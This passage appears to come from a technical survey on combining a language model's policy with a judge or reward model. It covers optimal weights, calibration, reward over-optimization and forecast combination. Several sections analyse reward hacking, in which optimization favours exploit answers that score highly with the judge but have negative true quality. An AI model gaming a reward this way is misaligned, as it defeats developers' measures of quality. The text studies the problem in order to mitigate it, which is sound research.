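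The choice of pool can also change decisions. Suppose a system must decide whether to send an answer to a human reviewer, and the loss from a review is 20% of the loss from a faulty answer. Review is then worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.2. With independent evidence, the multiplicative pool had the lowest possible avoidable loss per answer, 0.165 times the loss from a faulty answer. A mismatched pool raised this to 0.182. At a threshold of 0.5, the three pools led to the same decisions.

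### Weights for correlated sources

Wang and colleagues give a formula for sources that are neither independent nor identical, based on a model of their errors. For each yes/no question, let L₁ and L₂ be the log-odds that the policy and the judge give to the correct answer. A positive value means the source favors the correct answer. The model assumes that, across questions, L₁ and L₂ follow a joint normal distribution with means μ = (μ₁, μ₂) and covariance matrix Σ.

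With weights w = (a, b), the pool gives the correct answer log-odds of aL₁ + bL₂. This sum has mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw. The pool's top answer is correct when the sum is positive, which has probability

Φ( wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change this ratio, so one can fix wᵀμ at 1 and look for the smallest variance. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, 2Σw, must be proportional to μ. The best weights and the resulting accuracy are therefore

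w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ and Φ( √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) )

For two sources with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, this becomes

a ∝ μ₁σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂μ₂

b ∝ μ₂σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂μ₁

Suppose both means are 1, the policy's variance is 1 and the judge's is 4. The policy alone is right with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, and the judge alone with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.691. If they are uncorrelated, the policy should have four times the judge's weight. The pool then has an accuracy of 0.868, but equal weights would reduce it to 0.814, below that of the policy alone. Correlation changes the results as follows:

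| Correlation | Judge weight if the policy weight is 1 | Accuracy with the best weights | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.868 | 0.814 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.847 | 0.789 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.843 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | −0.36 | 0.913 | 0.752 |

At a correlation of 0.5 the judge adds nothing, although it is right 69% of the time on its own. Above 0.5 its weight is negative, because its errors then resemble magnified versions of the policy's, and subtracting a fraction of the judge's log-odds removes more error than signal. In general, the weaker source's weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds its μ/σ divided by the stronger source's μ/σ.

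At a correlation of 0.6, giving the judge a negative weight improves on the policy alone by only 0.2 percentage points. A small error in estimating μ or Σ could easily cancel that gain, so ignoring the judge would be almost as good.

Correlation also limits the value of adding more judges. For m equally good sources with mean 1, variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, Wang and colleagues derive an accuracy of

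Φ( √( m / (σ²(1 + ρ(m − 1))) ) )

Ten uncorrelated judges like the one in the example would together be right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, they would be right 81% of the time, and adding more judges would not raise that above 84%.

The 4-to-1 ratio in the uncorrelated case doesn't contradict the claim that accuracy doesn't determine the weights, because the sources in this example aren't calibrated. Under the normal model, the log-odds ℓ that a source gives for "yes" center on μ if "yes" is correct and on −μ if "no" is correct. The ratio of the two densities at ℓ is exp(2μℓ/σ²), so with even prior odds, the log-odds given the report should be 2μℓ/σ². This equals ℓ only if σ² = 2μ, so a source is calibrated only if its variance is twice its mean.

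The policy's variance is 1, so the correct log-odds are twice what it reports (k = 1/2), and its weight should be 2. The judge's variance is 4, so the correct log-odds are half what it reports (k = 2), and its weight should be 1/2. The 4-to-1 ratio comes entirely from the 1/k rule. If both sources were calibrated first, equal weights would achieve the full accuracy of 0.868.

This calculation also determines the scale of the weights. Setting w to exactly 2Σ⁻¹μ makes the pool calibrated, even when the sources are correlated. In the uncorrelated case, a system that samples from the calibrated pool would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 87% if it always chose the top answer. Larger weights would bring the accuracy of sampling closer to 87%, but the pool's probabilities would then overstate its accuracy.

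### Extremizing and the policy's temperature

Forecasters often find that an average of several forecasts is too cautious. Extremizing moves the average toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. On the log-odds scale, this means multiplying the average log-odds of n forecasts by a factor γ, so each forecast gets a weight of γ/n and the weights sum to γ. A factor of 1 gives the equally weighted geometric pool, and a factor of n gives the multiplicative pool.

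Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremizing, according to Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's later paper, *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2015). First, probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors in forecasts near either end tend to pull their average toward the middle. This mainly affects averages of probabilities rather than of log-odds. Second, each forecaster rightly stays closer to the middle because they lack evidence that the group as a whole has more of.

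Satopää and colleagues illustrate the second reason with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one toss land heads. Each gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed, whether or not they saw the same toss. If they saw the same toss, the right combined probability is also 2/3, so γ should be 1. If they saw different tosses, the right combined probability is 4/5, so γ should be 2.

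To handle forecasters who share some of their evidence, Satopää and colleagues model the evidence as many small positive and negative pieces. The event happens if their sum is positive, and each forecaster sees the sum of only some pieces. This is like predicting an election when each forecaster has counted the ballots from only some districts.

In this model, even weights of 1 can be too small. Suppose two forecasters have seen separate 30% shares of the evidence and both report 0.7. Their combined evidence supports a probability of 0.92, but multiplying their odds gives only 0.84. If each had seen a separate half, together they would know the outcome for certain. Multiplying the odds gives too low a probability because it requires the two shares to be independent given the outcome, and here they are independent only before the outcome is known. If a candidate won, a poor result in half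 of the districts implies a good result in the other half.

How much to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. For two forecasters who have each seen 30% of the evidence, the median ideal factor is 2.6 if they share none of it, 1.5 if they share half of what each has seen, and 1 if they share all of it. These factors apply on the probit scale, which uses normal quantiles and is close to log-odds. Satopää and colleagues show that a little extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt unless everyone uses the same evidence, though it can still hurt in an individual case. They expect the right amount to rise with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to fall when they collaborate or the problem is hard.

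*Aggregating forecasts* reports that fitted factors ranged from 1.16 to 3.92 in an earlier study by Satopää and others. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) describes Philip Tetlock's work on a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. When a diverse group gave an event a 30% chance, an accurate algorithm would lower this to 15% or 10%, using factors of about 2.0 and 2.6. In a group of 50 forecasters, a factor of 2.6 gives each one a weight of about 0.05, far below the weight of 1 for calibrated, independent sources, so such a group probably shares a lot of evidence, is very overconfident, or both.

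For a single source, extremizing is the same as lowering its temperature. Raising a policy's probabilities to the power a and rescaling them gives the policy a temperature of 1/a, which is why Wang and colleagues describe the policy weight as an inverse temperature. Suppose a policy gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 and is right in 69% of such cases. Its odds are 1.5 to 1 but should be about 2.25 to 1, so its k is 1/2 and its weight should be 2, which is a temperature of 0.5. An overconfident policy should have a weight below 1 and a temperature above 1.

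The standard KL-regularized target fixes the policy weight at 1, so it leaves the policy's confidence unchanged. Changing a language model's sampling temperature only approximates a different weight. The usual method applies the exponent to each next-token distribution and renormalizes at every step, which generally gives a different result from applying the exponent to the probabilities of whole replies.

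### What a reward model's score measures

To apply the 1/k rule to a judge, we need to know how its score relates to the log-odds of being correct. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two replies' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Zhao describes the training as logistic regression on these differences. Because these scores reflect preferences, uses that depend on correctness, such as safety checks, need an additional calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

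The conversion depends on how well preferences track correctness. Suppose one reply in a pair is correct, the other is incorrect, and their scores differ by one point. Raters prefer the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time, but it may be the correct one only 60% of the time, for example because raters share a bias toward confident prose. One point is then worth log(1.5) = 0.41 units of evidence about correctness, so a judge with otherwise independent evidence should have b = 0.41, or λ = 2.5.

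The score can also understate the evidence. A gap of one point means that a single rater has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring reply. If raters make mostly independent mistakes, a reply that 73% of them prefer may almost always be the better one. If it is better 95% of the time, one point is worth 2.94 units and λ should be 0.34. The right values of λ for the two reward models differ by a factor of seven, even though both models could be perfectly calibrated as predictors of preferences.

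When a system chooses among more than two replies, predictions that are calibrated on pairs may not be calibrated on top choices. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, which defines separate kinds of calibration for pairs, top choices and full rankings. Suppose half of all raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. Raters split evenly on each pair, so a reward model that gives all three replies the same score predicts every comparison correctly. But exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives B a probability of 1/3 of being the top choice, although no rater puts B first.

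Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model scores four candidate replies. They exponentiated and rescaled the scores to get probabilities, as in the judge's distribution q, and compared these with how often each reply was the right choice. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that quality is more a matter of degree in the first two areas, while a small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong. A judge weight that suits safety questions may therefore be wrong for mathematics, even with the same reward model.

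These conversions also assume that the pairs are typical. A system that searches many replies for the highest score tends to select ones whose scores are too high.

### Choosing weights without a track record

The methods above need to know how often each source is right. Kárný, in *Optimized Geometric Pooling of Probabilities for Information Fusion and Forgetting*, derives weights from the distributions themselves. The rule starts with prior weights w₀ that sum to one and chooses the new weights w = (w₁, w₂), also summing to one, that minimize

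KL(w‖w₀) − log Σ p(y)^w₁ · q(y)^w₂

where the sum runs over all answers y. The first term keeps the weights close to their prior values. The second equals the weighted average KL divergence of the geometric pool from its sources, so it is small when the weight is concentrated on one source or the sources agree. In the running example with equal prior weights, the policy gets 0.51 and the judge 0.49.

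Kárný tested the rule on a simulated four-state process whose transition probabilities changed over time. At each of 2,000 steps, the method pooled an updated distribution with the original prior to gradually forget old data. The mean absolute prediction error was 0.86, compared with 0.92 for fixed equal weights. Kárný calls the improvement typical but says there are exceptions.

The paper also states that the optimal weights are unique, which is not true when the sources disagree strongly. Suppose one source gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and the prior weights are equal. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 minimize the expression in either order, so the pooled probability could be 0.75 or 0.25, and the rule doesn't determine which. Equal weights would give 0.5, but they give the expression a larger value. With equal prior weights, opposite reports cause this problem once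 they are more extreme than about 0.88 and 0.12.

*Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities* (Kárný, 2026) uses a different condition, choosing weights so that the geometric pool has the same KL divergence from every source. The weights are 0.53 and 0.47 in the paper's example. For the reports of 0.9 and 0.1, the condition gives equal weights and a pooled probability of 0.5. The full method pools geometrically within regions where the sources overlap and linearly across regions.

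Neither rule uses μ or Σ. The later one would give those two reports equal weights even if one source had been right 95% of the time and the other 55%. The earlier one can account for past performance only through the prior weights, which Kárný lets the user learn from data. Both rules also make the weights sum to one, which is generally too cautious for calibrated sources with independent evidence.

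## How errors in the judge limit its weight

The weights in the previous section depend on how accurately the judge has scored the policy's typical answers. Raising the judge's weight makes high-scoring answers more common, including any that score highly only because the judge is wrong about them. A system that selects by the judge's scores can therefore choose overrated answers even if the judge is accurate on typical ones.

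### Errors that are independent of quality

Some errors do little harm. Suppose the judge's score is the gold reward plus random noise that averages zero and is independent of the gold reward. Let G be the variance of the gold reward across the policy's answers and N the variance of the noise. If both are normally distributed and the policy's average answer has gold reward m, the expected gold reward of an answer with score r is

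m + (r − m) · G / (G + N)

The fraction G/(G + N) is the reliability ratio. If the two variances are equal, it is 1/2, so an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this formula and calls the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

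To average over the noise, one can put the expected gold reward into the target in place of the score. The constants vanish in the rescaling, which leaves

p(y) · exp( (1/λ) · G/(G + N) · r(y) )

The judge's weight is therefore 1/λ times the reliability ratio, which is 0.5 when the signal and noise variances are equal. In that case, averaging the scores of four raters with independent noise would cut the noise variance N to a quarter and raise the ratio to 0.8. If a judge is trained to predict the average gold reward of answers like the one it sees, its scores already include this correction, and shrinking them again would be a mistake.

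Under these assumptions, a judge weight of b raises the expected gold reward by bG and produces a KL divergence of b²(G + N)/2. If λ and the variances G and N all equal 1, a weight of 1 raises the expected gold reward by 1, but the KL penalty is also 1, so the net gain is zero. A weight of 0.5 raises the reward by 0.5 with a penalty of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25.

When the judge's noise is independent of the gold reward, giving the judge more weight never lowers the gold reward. The factor exp(b·(gold + noise)) splits into exp(b·gold) and exp(b·noise), so the distribution of gold reward is the same as with a perfect judge of the same weight. The noise only moves the system further from the policy than necessary. Someone who wanted the highest gold reward and didn't mind the distance would have no reason to reduce the weight.

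### An answer that exploits the judge

Now suppose the policy can give three kinds of answer. An ordinary answer has probability 0.799, score 0 and gold reward 0. A good answer has probability 0.2, score 2 and gold reward 1. An exploit has probability 0.001, score 8 and gold reward −1. If we draw pairs of different answers from this policy, the judge ranks 99.4% of them correctly. With a policy weight of 1, the target changes with the judge weight b as follows:

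| b | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected score | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.799 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.703 | 0.290 | 0.007 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.53 | 0.553 | 0.399 | 0.048 | 1.18 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.381 | 0.427 | 0.192 | 2.39 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.152 | 0.281 | 0.567 | 5.10 | −0.29 |

The expected gold reward peaks near b = 0.53. Above about b = 0.78, the system does worse than the policy alone, although the expected score keeps rising.

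*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models (often used to generate images), explains such failures with the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the target. Here the ratio of the exploit's probability to the good answer's is (0.001/0.2)·exp(6b), so the exploit becomes the more likely answer once b exceeds about 0.88. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer under the policy, that threshold would rise only to 2.03, because it depends on the logarithm of the policy's probability. A low probability under the policy therefore gives weak protection against a large error in the score.

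*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds how much selection can magnify a judge's errors. The judge's average error under the new policy is at most its root-mean-square error on its training answers times a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the root-mean-square ratio of new to old probabilities, with the mean taken over the old distribution.

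In the example, two points of score correspond to one point of gold reward for the ordinary and good answers. On that scale, the judge overrates the exploit by 5 and makes no other error, so its root-mean-square error under the policy is 0.16. At b = 1, the coverage coefficient is 17.9, which bounds the average error at 2.84. The actual average error is 2.83. The bound is nearly exact because the judge's only error is on the answer whose probability grows most.

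The rate at which expected gold reward changes with b equals the covariance between gold reward and score under the current target. With independent noise, this covariance is the variance of the gold reward, which can't be negative. With the exploit, it is 0.31 at b = 0, zero near b = 0.53 and −2.5 at b = 1. Errors are therefore harmful when they stop a higher score from being evidence of higher quality among the answers that selection favors. Even large errors don't do this if they are independent of quality, but a single error on one answer in a thousand can.

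### Over-optimization in experiments

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which gold reward rose and then declined, a pattern researchers call over-optimization. The gold reward came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They optimized policies against the smaller models either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

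Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

- **Best-of-n:** d · (c₁ − c₂·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d · (c₁ − c₂·log d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller c₂. Under the best-of-n formula, halving c₂ doubles the peak gold reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

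The independent noise described above can't produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers in the training data were usually better, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

They also found that adding an explicit KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The result suggests that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not improve the direction it moves in.

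Some training methods fit the policy directly to human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes how these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, change with divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data show that win rates rise and then fall more firmly than they support the exact formula. Removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem, because the errors are in the comparisons and in what the policy infers from them.

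Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh answers as the policy changes. If the constants stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds add c₂·d·log(k) to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimization but the gains shrink over successive rounds.

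How far a policy should move also depends on how much data the judge has learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves two limits on the gain in gold reward, for a model in which gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With a KL divergence of K, the gain is at most σ·√(2K), even if the judge is perfect. The data also limits the gain, because M comparisons relevant to the prompt involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ·√(2·log(2M)) above average. The attainable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

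The paper tested how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57%. The experiment therefore barely distinguishes the first two. Reweighting sampled answers by exp(b·r), as in the KL-regularized target, gave similar results.

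These results imply that the KL divergence should grow with log M, which roughly doubles when the number of relevant comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. If scores are approximately normal, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the judge weight b, so 500 times as much data justifies only about 1.4 times the weight.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can fail completely if extreme scores are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

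For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ under the original policy, so scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% increases the expected score by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the original probability of a score above t were exp(−t) instead, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% would result in a KL divergence of about 9.9.

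A policy that stays close to the starting policy can't gain much gold reward if the gold reward is light-tailed. The expected score can therefore grow without limit while the gold reward stays at its starting level, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The standard target doesn't exist in this case, because the average of exp(r/λ) under the starting policy is infinite for every λ. Kwa and colleagues don't predict that training will find these policies, since the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

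Kwa and colleagues prove that if the judge's errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded gold reward, the expected gold reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero. They also show that it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of gold reward. In their example, the gold reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge's errors have variance 4 when the gold reward is between −1 and 1 and are zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from this middle range, so the expected gold reward stays bounded as selection becomes stricter. It approaches 1, rather than 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because selection still favors the best answers within that range.

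To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models. They also used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. They then searched directly for high-scoring text. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the expected score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13. Reward models like these seem to be light-tailed, so they attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between errors and quality.

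Limiting scores to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tailed failure but doesn't make a judge safe. The exploit scored only 8. A cap of 2 would have prevented the damage in that example, but it would have erased the difference between a good answer and an exceptional one. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would remove its incentive to consider very large gains and losses.

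### Finding the peak from gold labels

If the gold reward rises and then falls, a developer can look for the best judge weight by measuring the gold reward on a sample of answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this for methods that select among sampled answers without retraining the model. Each method has a parameter that controls how strongly it selects, such as n in best-of-n sampling or b when it picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(b·r).

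They state a theorem that expected gold reward has at most one peak or trough as this parameter increases. It has three main assumptions:

- increasing the parameter shifts probability toward higher scores, and does so more strongly the higher the score (a monotone likelihood ratio);
- the derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to the parameter increases with its score;
- the gold reward is bounded and non-negative.

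These assumptions aren't sufficient. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution under the policy and an answer with score r has gold reward 1 + sin(r). Under the target p·exp(b·r), where b is the judge's weight, scores are normally distributed with mean b. The expected gold reward is then 1 + 0.61·sin(b), which has infinitely many peaks. The conclusion does hold for targets of this form if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the score increases. The exploit example meets this condition because its gold rewards, in order of score, are 0, 1 and −1.

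With this extra condition, gold reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call the last two patterns "reward hacking" and "reward grokking". The pattern depends on whether gold reward increases or decreases with the score at each end of the range.

The HedgeTune procedure needs a set of answers with both judge scores and gold rewards. It converts the judge's scores to percentile ranks, estimates the rate at which the expected gold reward changes with the parameter, and uses a standard root-finding method to find the value where that rate is zero. For selection by exp(b·r), this is where the covariance between gold reward and rank is zero. The gold labels could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every answer, since the developer needs them only once.

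In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt. The judge's scores were correct except at the top of the range, where higher scores meant lower gold reward. Even when this error affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned selection achieved about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n sampling once n reached about 50.

They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers per prompt. When gold reward rose and then fell, the procedure found a setting near the peak. In some runs the judge disagreed with the gold reward from the start, and the best choice was to ignore the judge.

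The sample must contain the errors that matter. If a developer labels 100 answers drawn from the policy in the exploit example, there is a 90% chance that none of them is an exploit. With 1,000 answers, the chance is still 37%. If the sample contains no exploit, the estimated gold reward keeps rising with b, and the procedure finds no peak. Labeling the highest-scoring answers from a much larger sample would find the exploit with fewer labels, but the developer would have to correct for having chosen them by score.

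### When the judge reports its uncertainty

Another approach uses a judge that gives a distribution over possible scores for each answer. Such a distribution can come from an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained separately. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should then replace the score in the target, and derive two candidates:

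- **Optimistic:** λ · log E[ exp(r/λ) ]
- **Pessimistic:** −λ · log E[ exp(−r/λ) ]

Here E is the average over the judge's possible scores for one answer. The optimistic version averages the "optimality" probability from Levine's framework over the possible scores and converts the result back to a score. In the pessimistic version, an imaginary adversary chooses the distribution of scores that minimizes the average score plus λ times the KL divergence from the judge's own distribution.

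If the possible scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2λ) in the pessimistic version and μ + σ²/(2λ) in the optimistic one. Uncertainty that is the same for every answer has no effect, because the rescaling cancels the extra term. Suppose the scores for the ordinary and good answers are certain, but the exploit's score has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. With λ = 1, the exploit's effective reward is 0 in the pessimistic version and 16 in the optimistic one. The expected gold reward is then 0.65 in the pessimistic version and almost exactly −1 in the optimistic one, compared with −0.29 when the target uses the mean.

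Several common ways of combining an ensemble are special cases or approximations of the pessimistic formula. Suppose eight reward models give an answer a score of 8 and two give it −1. With λ = 1, the results are:

| Rule | Effective reward |
|---|---|
| Optimistic formula | 7.8 |
| Mean of the ensemble | 6.2 |
| Pessimistic formula | 0.6 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.3 |
| Lowest score | −1 |

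The pessimistic formula approaches the mean as λ grows and the lowest score as λ approaches zero. The variance rule is exact only for normal distributions, and with λ = 0.5 it would give −6.8 here, far below any score in the ensemble.

Someone who trusts the judge's distribution and wants the highest expected gold reward, minus the KL penalty, should use each answer's mean score rather than the optimistic or the pessimistic formula, because that objective depends only on the mean. The optimistic formula rewards uncertainty for its own sake, as in Levine's example of the gamble. Pessimism makes sense when the judge's distribution may be too favorable to the answers that selection will find. How pessimistic to be is a separate choice from how far the policy may move, and Hahami and colleagues say they use one λ for both only for simplicity.

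Pessimism also requires the judge's uncertainty to be informative. If all ten reward models gave the exploit a score of 8, the variance would be zero and the formula would leave the score unchanged. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensemble members shared failure modes. They also note that a variance estimate from five models has a typical relative error of 71%.

### When the policy is wrong

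A small judge weight protects against exploits by keeping rare answers rare, but it also suppresses rare answers that are excellent. If the third answer in the exploit example had a gold reward of 4 instead of −1, every gold reward would be exactly half the score. The expected gold reward would then be 2.55 at b = 1, but only 0.59 at b = 0.53, the best weight when the answer was an exploit. The policy's probabilities and the judge's scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence about high-scoring answers.

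The loss is greatest with a reliable verifier. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer probability 0.9 and the correct answer probability one in a million, and the verifier scores them 0 and 1. The correct answer becomes more likely than the wrong one only if b exceeds 13.7 or, equivalently, λ is below 0.073. Even a λ of 0.1 would leave the wrong answer about 40 times as likely as the correct one.

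Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, observed a similar problem in a small language model that learned addition. They trained it on numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to handle the extra digit and was often wrong. Under the standard penalty, the model's probability of getting these tokens right often rose and then returned to its starting level.

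Vassoyan and colleagues weaken the penalty without removing it. They multiply the penalty at each token by a measure of the starting model's certainty, so it is weakest where that model is unsure. This gives the judge more influence at those tokens and leaves the rest of the policy largely protected. The modified penalty clearly outperformed the standard one, though only in tests of one small model on a simple task. As they acknowledge, it can't correct errors that the starting model makes confidently. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning runs, because the judge's score rose further above the gold reward when they used it.

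Lowering the policy weight for all answers is a cruder solution because it helps rare exploits as well as rare correct answers. In the exploit example with b = 0.53, cutting the policy weight from 1 to 0.5 lowers the expected gold reward from 0.35 to −0.21.

A judge can also have too little influence when its scores for likely answers are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a judge's scores vary little across the answers a policy usually gives, even if the judge ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate judge with larger gaps between its scores can therefore raise the gold reward faster. The same judge may separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly, so a weight that suits one policy may not suit another. Razin and colleagues therefore warn that accuracy measured on other models'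 answers can be misleading.

The policy's own distribution can sometimes reveal the judge's mistakes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, study verifiers that compare answers with a key containing errors. They call a wrong entry "active" if the policy can generate it, in which case training reinforces it, and "inactive" if the policy never does. An inactive entry doesn't teach a wrong answer, but it wastes the attempts on that problem because they all receive the same score.

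Their method replaces an entry in the key with the policy's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and is becoming more frequent. They tested it by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems. When half the key consisted of inactive errors, the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%, close to the 44.5% that ordinary training achieved when only a tenth of the key was wrong. The method's theory assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key. If the policy instead shares the key's mistakes, its most common answer will confirm them.

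## Why estimated weights often lose to equal weights

The best weights depend on how large each source's errors are and how closely the errors are correlated. People have to estimate both from past cases, and those estimates contain errors too. Over more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts, economists have repeatedly found that a simple average does at least as well as a combination with estimated weights. They call this the forecast combination puzzle.

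### The best weight for two forecasts

Bates and Granger worked out the standard solution in 1969. Take two forecasts of the same number, such as next quarter's economic growth, and let e₁ and e₂ be their errors. Both forecasts are unbiased, so each error averages zero. If the first forecast has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the combined error is

w·e₁ + (1 − w)·e₂ = e₂ − w·(e₂ − e₁)

Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the variances of the two errors and c their covariance. Let D be the variance of the difference e₂ − e₁, which equals σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c. The variance of the combined error is then

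V(w) = σ₂² − 2w·(σ₂² − c) + w²·D

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight, and completing the square shows what any other weight costs:

w\* = (σ₂² − c) / D

V(w) = V\* + (w − w\*)²·D

Here V\* is the error variance at the best weight, and equal weights add (w\* − 1/2)²·D to it. With more than two forecasts, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times a vector of ones, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors. This is the earlier formula for correlated sources, Σ⁻¹μ, with all the means equal.

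### The price of estimating the weight

The combined error is what remains of e₂ after subtracting w times e₂ − e₁. The best weight is therefore the slope in a regression of e₂ on e₂ − e₁, and anyone with a record of T past cases can estimate it by least squares. The variance of the estimated slope is about V\*/(T·D). An error in the weight raises the expected squared error by the square of that error times D, so the average increase is

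V\*/(T·D) · D = V\*/T

Estimation is worthwhile when V\*/T is smaller than the cost of equal weights. The two are the same at the break-even number of cases,

T₀ = V\* / ((w\* − 1/2)²·D) = 4·(σ₁²σ₂² − c²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)²

For uncorrelated errors, two examples give:

| Error variances | Best weight w\* | V\* | Variance with equal weights | Cost of equal weights | Break-even T₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
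| 1 and 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 24 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.0045 | 120 |

With quarterly data, 24 cases take six years to collect and 120 take thirty. These break-even points are slightly too low. When errors are normally distributed, estimating the weight adds exactly V\*/(T − 2) to the expected squared error, which raises the break-even points to 26 and 122. Even knowing the best weight exactly would give a squared error only 4% lower than equal weights in the first example and 0.8% lower in the second.

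Events that no forecaster could have foreseen make estimation harder still. Suppose such events add a shared shock with variance 4 to both errors in the first example. The shock cancels out of e₂ − e₁, so the best weight and the loss from using equal weights stay the same. But V\* rises from 0.6 to 4.6, which raises the break-even point from 24 cases to 184.

Combining m forecasts means estimating m − 1 weights, which adds about (m − 1)·V\*/T to the error variance. With seven forecasts and T = 100 past cases, the increase is about 6%.

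### The evidence for the puzzle

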